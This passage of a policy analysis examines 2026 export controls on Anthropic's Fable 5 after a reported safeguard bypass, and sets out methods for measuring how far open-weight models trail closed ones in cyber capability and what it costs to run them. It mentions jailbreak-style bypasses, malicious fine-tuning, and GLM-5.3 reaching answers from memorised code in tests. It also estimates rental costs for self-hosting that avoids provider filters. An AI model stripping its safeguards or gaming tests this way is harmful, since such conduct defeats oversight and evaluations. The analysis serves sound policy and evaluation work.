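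The two sides disagree about how Anthropic responded. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had provided no details and that Anthropic had never refused a fix (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

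Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence. Mondaq identifies two legal grounds. The 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate rule lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

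Both grounds were open to challenge. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer of Anthropic sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

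That omission would have made any availability test impossible. The second ground identifies a user, foreign military intelligence, which can afford to run an open-weight substitute. But without a stated task, nobody could check whether a particular substitute was adequate. On 18 June four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the missing comparison. Their *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asked whether the capability was unique to one model, whether unrestricted open-weight models had it too, and whether the department had evaluated every model against the same standard.

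Officials did describe the danger to reporters, telling Fox Business that the workaround had opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026), a news report based on unnamed sources, says that White House officials had also asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem, and that the agency believed users could strip away Fable 5's guardrails. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, testified that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He placed the job of assessing models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, as S&P Global (2026) reports.

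None of these statements came with test results. Together they claim that someone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards gains everything Mythos 5 can do, and that nobody can get that much from another model.

Anthropic's substitute test addressed neither claim. In it, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic lists eight models for the one exploit in the Amazon report, and all eight reproduced it, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic disputed the first claim separately, saying that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and that no tester had found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

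The test is good evidence that the behaviour in the Amazon report was not unique to Fable 5 and that anyone able to run Kimi K2.7 could get it. One success by one other model is enough to refute a claim of uniqueness, so it matters little here that Anthropic did not publish the number of runs, the token budgets or the number of false alarms. Anthropic wanted the other models to succeed and may have kept trying until they did, but a model that succeeds only on the twentieth attempt can still do the task.

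The test doesn't show that the full capability of Mythos 5 was available. Haiku 4.5 did as well as Fable 5, so the task was too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. A task that every model passes can't support or undermine the argument that Mythos-class cyber capabilities were "oversold", though Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* takes the results as support for it. A fair test of the officials' second claim would have used unknown flaws in real software and required the models to combine them into a working attack.

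Outside experts agreed with Anthropic but didn't replicate its test. The security professionals who protested the order wrote in a letter that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at this work. They named Kimi 2.7 among the models that could reproduce the reported findings, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But Moussouris, who signed the letter, wrote at the time that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper.

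On 22 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), yet the government put no export control on the OpenAI model. These scores weaken the claim that no other model reached the level of Mythos, at least for known vulnerabilities. But GPT-5.5-Cyber is a closed model, so its score doesn't show that an attacker could get the capability without OpenAI's permission.

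Lutnick's department evaluated what he called "diversion risks" before he exempted the trusted partners on 26 June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By the time the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

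*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes a public statement in which Lutnick credited two weeks of work with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and did not mention substitutes. Anthropic had argued from the first day that other models could do the same, but Herrera and Nolan report that officials were not persuaded. The case is therefore a poor precedent for anyone who hopes to end a control by proving that the capability is available elsewhere. Anthropic's visible changes before the controls ended were to its safeguards and its cooperation with the government.

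On the same day, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating the severity of bypasses. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The first of the four criteria is capability gain, meaning how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools. A bypass scores low if widely available tools, including weaker models, can reach the same capability, and high if it can significantly speed up even experts. The other criteria are how many different offensive tasks the bypass works for, how much effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack, and how easily people can find it.

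Capability gain is marginal risk applied to a bypass, and a matched test can measure it. On Anthropic's results, the Amazon bypass would score low. The officials' fear that it opened up everything belongs under the second criterion, so the scale would at least have separated two issues that the June dispute confused. But Anthropic's definition of capability gain doesn't specify a user. A bypass might greatly help a beginner but add nothing for an expert who can already do the same work with free tools, and it isn't clear which of them should determine the score.

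### Testing a model at its most dangerous

OpenAI faced the substitute question in August 2025 as a developer deciding whether to release the weights of its gpt-oss models. Because users can retrain published weights, testing the models only as OpenAI had built them would have missed part of the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

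For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model had access to a web browser during this training. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They then compared the retrained models with closed and open-weight models.

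The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have added slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance them. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, at least one existing open model, with no special training, came close to the retrained gpt-oss on most of the biological tests.

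OpenAI deliberately made this comparison unequal by retraining gpt-oss but not the competing open models, which should have made gpt-oss look more dangerous. A finding of little added risk is more convincing when the elicitation favours the opposite result.

### Errors that bias the comparison

Weak elicitation is probably the easiest error to make. If the assessor underestimates the open-weight model, the capability looks scarcer and the control more useful than they are, while underestimating the controlled model makes the capability look more widely available than it is. The cause may be trivial, such as an output limit that cuts answers off. To check for this, the assessor can first run each model on a public benchmark and compare the result with the score its developer published. If the result is well below the published score, the assessor should find out why before going on.

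Differences in tools can be mistaken for differences between models. Suppose a company sells its model with software that lets it run code, search files and keep notes, and with these it solves 70 percent of the tasks. An assessor gives an open-weight model only the text of each task, and it solves 40 percent. The assessor then tests both models under matching conditions. With text alone, the company's model scores 50 percent, and with comparable tools the open-weight model scores 58 percent. The gap is therefore 10 points without tools and 12 with them, so most of the original 30-point gap came from the software. The assessor should use the 12-point gap if attackers can download or write similar software. Otherwise, the toolset is part of what the control protects, and the assessor should say so.

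Leaked test items usually make models look more alike than they are. A model trained on the solution to a problem can repeat it without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. Leaked solutions have had the most time to enter the training data of the most recently trained model. In an availability test, that is often the open-weight model, so the leak makes the capability look more widely available than it is.

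The Amazon report's mix of known CVEs and newly planted flaws suggests a way to check for memorized answers. The CVEs may have appeared in a model's training data, but the planted flaws could not have if the researchers kept them private. Separate scores for the two groups would be more informative than a combined one. If a model finds 80 percent of the CVEs and 35 percent of the planted flaws, some of its answers may come from training data. The planted flaws may also be harder. To check this, the assessor needs a second model that finished training before the CVEs appeared. If that model scores about the same on both groups, difficulty is an unlikely explanation for the first model's 45-point gap.

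## Measuring how many months open models trail

A matched test shows whether an open-weight model can replace a controlled one today. But controls last for months or years, so officials also need to know how long closed models keep their lead. Analysts measure this as a lag, the time from the release of the first closed model at a given level of performance to the release of the first open-weight model at that level. The measured lag depends heavily on the test. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators estimated that one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, trailed closed models by about four, six or seven months.

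### From scores to months

To calculate how far an open model lags, the analyst scores open and closed models on the same scale and compares release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) writes the lag as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score or a higher one.

yaroslavvb applies this to an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models by combining their results on difficult tests. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model in June, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60.

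The figure of 3.4 months counts back to the date when closed models reached 51. An official considering a control on Fable 5 wants to know when an open-weight model will reach 60, which requires a forecast. The simplest way to make one is to assume that open models will keep trailing by the same number of months, but that assumption may be wrong.

Analysts can also start from the gap in points and convert it into months:

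months behind = 12 × (points behind ÷ points the frontier gains in a year)

An open model that is 5 points behind on an index trails by 4 months if the index rises 15 points a year, and by 6 months if it rises 10 points a year. A gap in points therefore means little without the growth rate, which the analyst has to estimate from a small number of leading models.

### Matching models on cyber tasks

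In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, published its first measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. The paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed models on two kinds of test.

The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks covering skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades them by how much experience a person usually needs to complete them. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million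 tokens per attempt. AISI chose these 70 from a larger set of 96 so that it could compare the new models with old ones. It found the same matches when it ran the full set with 50 million tokens per task.

GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

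The second test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that experts build with deliberate weaknesses. In the range called "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps in sequence to finish the attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and averaged the number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months on this test, because it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new.

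AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The step count also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't get past a particular defence or because it lost track of a long plan. But an official worried about complete attacks may care more about the ranges, since they test whether a model can combine its skills.

AISI estimates that open models trail by four to seven months overall, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag has plausibly shrunk, but the newer estimate comes from only two models. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

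### One scale for many tests

AISI compared success rates on a fixed set of tasks. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, combines many benchmarks with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model succeeds is

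pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because these estimates account for task difficulty, CAISI can compare two models that took partly different tests.

The scale is easiest to read in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On CAISI's charts, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(d/400), so a lead of 400 points multiplies them by ten. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* incorrectly says that the probability is multiplied by ten. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1, a 91 percent chance of success. If the weaker model succeeds 10 percent of the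 time, the stronger one succeeds 53 percent of the time.

CAISI applied the method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models. DeepSeek's model scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76 percent chance of solving it and GPT-5.5 a 93 percent chance. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind.

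CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 on two scales, one fitted to all its benchmarks and the other to the cyber benchmarks alone. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it trailed by about six months. In cybersecurity it was similar to Opus 4.6, so it trailed by about four months, which agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks.

CAISI draws one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, counting a model as leading if it beats every earlier model from the same country. This roughly compares closed models with open ones, because most top American models are closed and many top Chinese ones are open, but there are exceptions. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, in November 2025, it scored 40.0 on the cyber benchmark Cybench. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which was already available,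 scored 49.5. An assessor who looked only at Chinese models would have underestimated how well downloadable models could do that kind of task.

Using a single ability score also assumes that a better model is better at everything. CAISI published results that fit this assumption badly. GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 on a set of capture-the-flag challenges and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, scored 65.6, a difference small enough to be chance. But on a test of building exploits, Mythos Preview led 57.2 to 40.7. No pair of ability scores can reproduce both results, so the fitted scores are a compromise between them. An official mainly worried about exploits should look at that test separately.

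### An index of general capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to the forum post *how far do open weights trail the frontier*, the ECI uses item response theory. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, or about 7 points.

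These pairs of numbers don't fit the conversion formula. By Epoch AI's own estimate, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would equal almost seven months instead of four.

Part of the difference may arise because the formula assumes that the frontier rises steadily, while it actually rises in steps, one for each release. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150.00 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.45 in November. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60. If GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were consecutive steps, Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to score at least 151.60, and the lag is 5.0 months. But on a straight line between the two, the frontier would have passed 151.60 in late September, and the lag would be 6.8 months. The first figure is shorter because it treats Kimi K2.6 as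 matching Gemini 3 Pro, which scored almost two points higher.

Small differences in score can also change which closed model an open model matches, and therefore its measured lag. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in April 2026, just under GPT-5, which gives it a lag of eight months. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have matched Gemini 3 Pro instead, and the lag would have dropped below five months. Epoch's uncertainty range for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.55 to 157.07, which is far wider than a tenth of a point. An analyst can avoid this false precision by calculating the lag across the whole range of plausible scores, or by averaging over several open models, as Epoch does.

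### One model with several lags

All the results for GLM-5.2 use the same release date, 16 June 2026, so they differ only because of which closed model it matched.

| Test | Closed model matched | Release date of that model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 |
| Narrow cyber tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 |
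| Combined cyber score, CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 |
| Combined overall score, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 |
| 32-step network attack, AISI | Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 |

The right lag to use for GLM-5.2 depends on what the control covers. It is about four months for a control on a tool that helps people with single security tasks, and closer to seven for a control meant to keep attackers from running whole intrusions automatically. The five lags average about five months, but that figure doesn't describe any capability a regulator could name.

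### Capabilities that no open model has matched

The method fails when no open-weight model has reached the closed model's level, because there is no second date to subtract from. This was the case for building exploits in June 2026. CAISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that tests a model on 41 recent flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark defines 16 possible achievements, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses, and the score is the percentage of these that the model reaches across all the flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2.

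Mythos Preview appeared in April, so by mid-June its level had gone unmatched for about two months. Statisticians call this observation censored because the analyst knows only that the lag is longer than two months. The right entry in a table of lags is "more than 2 months", with the date of the last check.

Leaving out capabilities that open models haven't yet matched makes open models seem closer than they are, because the capabilities that take longest to match are the most likely to be missing. Suppose closed models have reached five levels of performance, and open models matched four of them after 4, 5, 6 and 7 months. The fifth is still unmatched after 9 months. The average of the four known lags is 5.5 months. Counting the fifth as 9 months raises the average to 6.2, which is still too low because open models will take longer than that to match it. The median, or middle value, is 6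 months however long the fifth takes, so it is a safer summary when only a few levels remain unmatched.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the next open-weight candidate, in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. GLM-5.2's score was about three points higher than in CAISI's own report earlier that month, so small gaps on this benchmark shouldn't count for much. The most capable American models averaged 76.2 percent, as The Decoder reports. They were also able to run any code they chose on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, which Kimi K3 never managed.

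On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but well behind the best American models at 28.5. It finished the attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. Kimi K3 has therefore matched them only if the definition counts one success in ten attempts as enough. It has not matched them if the model must succeed at least half the time, so the lag at that level is censored.

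UK AISI / CAISI did not give a lag in months for Kimi K3. The model's combined cyber score had a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it was based only on ExploitBench.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

The strongest evidence that an open-weight model has caught up with Mythos Preview concerns GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would withhold the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published Anthropic's tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) and wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

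Anthropic ran 410 attempts on ExploitBench with each model. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), so GLM-5.3's success rate was about 0.89 times that of Mythos Preview. If all the attempts were independent, the 95 percent interval for this ratio would run from about 0.63 to 1.27, and GLM-5.3 would pass a margin of "at least half as often". The real interval is probably wider, because each model made about ten attempts at each of 41 flaws, and attempts at the same flaw may not be independent. These counts can't be compared with CAISI's score of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, which includes credit for partial progress.

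Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on 100 selected tasks from a private benchmark. It solved 4 percent of them, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had solved none. In a session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. This exploit is much closer to what officials feared in June than the simple tasks in the Fable 5 dispute were. However, one session with expert help can't establish how often the model would succeed alone.

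Anthropic competes with Z.ai and used these results to criticise its safeguards, which gave it a reason to present GLM-5.3 as dangerous. It also had a commercial reason to show its own model ahead. Other evaluators agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for open-weight models, but they disagree on how far behind it is:

- CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated a lag of around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.
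- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's cyber version of the ECI.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- The security company Irregular gave it 13 multistage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

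Counting back from the end of August, CAISI's estimate of four months gives late April, shortly after Mythos Preview appeared, while Epoch's estimate of six to seven months gives January or February, before it appeared. GLM-5.3 has therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview at completing exploits on one public benchmark, after four to five months. It has not matched it on Epoch's broader measure, and an assessor should still treat the lag behind Mythos Preview in cyber capability as a whole as censored. Newer closed models are further ahead. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios for Irregular, although these were not identical to the ones GLM-5.3 attempted.

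A model can be dangerous well before it matches the frontier. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working exploits for six recent releases, for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix points to the faulty code, but users who hadn't yet received the fix would have been just as vulnerable to the attack.

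### Release dates and sudden jumps

The lag is measured from release dates, although developers have their models earlier. Epoch AI lists both dates for OpenAI's o3, which was announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025. Counting from the announcement adds four months to the lag of any open model that matched o3. The right starting point depends on the purpose. To measure how long defenders have to prepare, the lag should be counted from when they can first use the closed model, which for Mythos Preview was its limited release in April 2026. To measure how far ahead a company's research is, it should be counted from when the model first works inside the company, though outsiders rarely learn that date.

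The end date needs the same care. Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing the weights can change a four-month lag by about an eighth.

Sudden jumps in the capability of closed frontier models cause larger errors. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. It warns that its four-to-seven-month result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat these jumps, because GLM-5.2 had only matched models from before them.

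Suppose an index has been rising 15 points a year and the best open model is 5 points behind, or four months. Then a new closed model scores 10 points higher than the previous best. The open model is now 15 points behind, which converts to a year at the same rate. Subtracting release dates still gives four months, because the open model still matches the same earlier closed model. If the jump came from a technique that others can quickly copy, four months may be closer to the truth. If it came from a training run that open developers can't afford, even a year may be too short. Reporting both figures at least shows readers that there was a jump.

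### Benchmarks that favour one side

Public benchmarks tend to make open models look better than they are, because the answers can leak and developers can choose which benchmarks to report. DeepSeek's own figures showed DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI put the lag at eight months, using a set of tests that it had fixed in advance and that included non-public ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 44 and 60.

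The forum post *how far behind are open models* finds a similar pattern across a wider set of results, with public benchmarks understating the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag of four months on public benchmarks would then be nearly eight. The post describes its data as imperfect, so the correction isn't exact enough to apply automatically, but it is a good reason to ask for a private test.

Memory can also distort tests that look new. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. If a model remembers the original code, it can spot the planted change by comparison. So keeping the flaws private, as the Amazon researchers could have done in their tests of Fable 5, is not enough when the surrounding code is public.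 The same concern applies to Anthropic's result on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in open-source software. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so it isn't clear whether open or closed models gain more from it.

Some errors make open models look worse than they are. *how far behind are open models* points out that people with private benchmarks may run Chinese models through outside hosts to protect their questions, and those hosts may serve a degraded version. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. Leaving out a prompt that Z.ai supplied also lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent.

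Very easy tests do not show the lag. On one set of mathematics problems, CAISI recorded 97.8 percent for GLM-5.2 and 95.0 percent for Mythos Preview. That test alone would put the lag at zero, but the same two models were 36 points apart on ExploitBench.

### Why a cyber lag cannot stand in for biology

Most detailed measurements of the lag so far concern cybersecurity, and AISI says that they support no inference about other capabilities. Lags vary between fields because developers train for different things and have access to different data. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have had weak results on exploits because Moonshot AI trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, as an adviser to the US government had alleged. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so those outputs would contain little about exploits. The allegation is unproven, but if the explanation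 is right, models trained on a closed model's outputs will lag most in the fields where closed providers refuse the most requests. GLM-5.3's results a few weeks later suggest that a developer can close such a gap quickly.

The available science scores are a poor guide to biological danger. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 and Mythos Preview scored 83.0, a much smaller gap than on exploits. These are short exam questions, but someone trying to make a pathogen has to carry out long laboratory procedures and work out why they fail. CAISI also put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2, but measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, without checking whether the answers were correct. To calculate a lag for biology, an assessor would need accuracy scores on tasks similar to that laboratory work, for both old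 closed models and new open ones.

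## Finding who can run a downloadable model and how far it has spread

When a developer publishes an open-weight model that matches a closed one, an intelligence agency might have it running the same day, while a small hospital may never manage to. To find out who can use such a substitute, an assessor works out what hardware it needs, what that hardware costs to rent and when each kind of user could start. The assessor separately examines whether anyone could still withdraw the model and how many people use it. The download totals in news reports are a poor guide to both.

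### How much memory a model needs

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The size of its weights depends on how many parameters it has (a parameter is, near enough, one weight) and how many bits the user stores for each one:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Multiplying a model's parameter count by the number of bits per parameter, then dividing by eight, gives the size of its weights in bytes. OpenAI's gpt-oss has two versions, with about 120 billion and 22 billion parameters, and OpenAI published most of the weights at roughly four bits each. The formula therefore gives about 60 gigabytes for the larger model and 11 for the smaller. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports consistent requirements of a single 80-gigabyte GPU for the larger model and 16 gigabytes of memory for the smaller.

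NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* page lists the model at 744 billion parameters, while some other pages list 753 billion, about 1 percent more. The weights take 1,488 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 744 at eight bits, and 372 at four bits. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the four-bit version should fit and the eight-bit version should not. PhalaCloud's page for a compressed copy, *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*, confirms both.

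Real models need somewhat more memory than the formula gives. The cloud company Vultr loaded GLM-5, an earlier model of the same size, at eight bits and measured about 768 gigabytes across eight GPUs. For GLM-5.2 at four bits, FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2 NVFP4* gives about 410 gigabytes, a tenth more than the formula, partly because the compression leaves some weights at higher precision. On eight H100s, the PhalaCloud copy leaves room for roughly 400,000 tokens. For the model's full limit of one million, PhalaCloud recommends eight H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each.

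Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it uses 104 billion parameters per token. All 2.8 trillion still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different parts. At the four bits per parameter Moonshot AI uses, they take 1,400 gigabytes. An assessor who put 104 billion into the formula would get 52 gigabytes and wrongly conclude that one GPU was enough.

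Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) for Kimi K3. Commey concludes that for people without such a system, a downloadable model is still far from usable. However, the model does not require that many chips. Hyperstack, which rents out GPUs, explains that the model runs more efficiently when many chips share fast connections. That efficiency matters much less to an attacker with one job to run than to a company with thousands of customers. The Kimi K3 page also lists a Dell server with B300 chips as compatible, and eight B300s have about 2,300 gigabytes of memory, so one such server can probably run the model, though slowly.

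### From hardware to price and number of users

Most people who want to run a large model for a short time would rent the hardware. The cost is the number of chips times the hourly price per chip times the number of hours. This table gives the cost for a 48-hour weekend, using invented prices of $3 an hour for an 80-gigabyte H100, $4 for an H200 and $6 for a B300.

| Model and bits per parameter | Weights by the formula (GB) | Hardware | Rent for 48 hours |
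|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, smaller, 4 bits | 11 | Home computer with 16 GB | None |
| gpt-oss, larger, 4 bits | 60 | 1 H100 | $144 |
| GLM-5.2, 4 bits | 372 | 8 H100s | $1,152 |
| GLM-5.2, 8 bits | 744 | 8 H200s | $1,536 |
| GLM-5.2, 16 bits | 1,488 | 16 H200s | $3,072 |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits, one server | 1,400 | 8 B300s | $2,304 |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits, as recommended | 1,400 | 64 B300s | $18,432 |

Buying eight H100s would cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices, more than 170 times the cost of renting them for a weekend. An assessor who considered only the purchase price would exclude many people who could easily afford to rent. Rental prices change quickly, so the assessor should record the price and its date.

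Third-party hosts lower the cost further by sharing a server among many customers. PhalaCloud reports that its copy of GLM-5.2 writes 118 tokens a second for one user, or about 20 million in 48 hours. ApX Machine Learning's *GLM-5.2* page lists a hosted price of $4.40 per million output tokens, so a host would charge about $90 for the same text, plus a charge for input. A lone renter pays about 13 times as much in this example, but gets privacy and avoids refusals from a provider's filters. The PhalaCloud copy writes 733 tokens a second when it handles 16 requests at once, which cuts the renter's cost per token to about a sixth.

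To estimate the number of plausible users, the assessor counts the members of each group of concern and removes those who lack something they need. Suppose police know of 2,000 criminal groups that break into computer networks. Of these, 1,500 could pay $1,152 for a weekend and 800 have someone who can set up a server with eight GPUs. Multiplying 2,000 by the two shares (75 percent and 40 percent) gives 600 groups with both. This assumes money and skill are unrelated, but a group with money can hire an engineer. If every group with an engineer can also pay, the number is 800.

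In this example, the lack of engineers is a bigger barrier than the rent. Halving the rent could not raise the number above 800, because the other groups would still have nobody to run the server. A host that did little to vet its customers would remove the need for an engineer, and all 1,500 groups that could afford the rent would become plausible users. The assessor should therefore count people who can run the model themselves separately from those who need a host, since a host can refuse customers.

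### What compression costs in performance

Quantization, the usual way to compress a model, stores each parameter in fewer bits. It can cut the hardware bill by half or more, but the rounding may make the model less capable. If it does, a capability test on the original weights would overstate what people can do with the compressed model on cheaper hardware.

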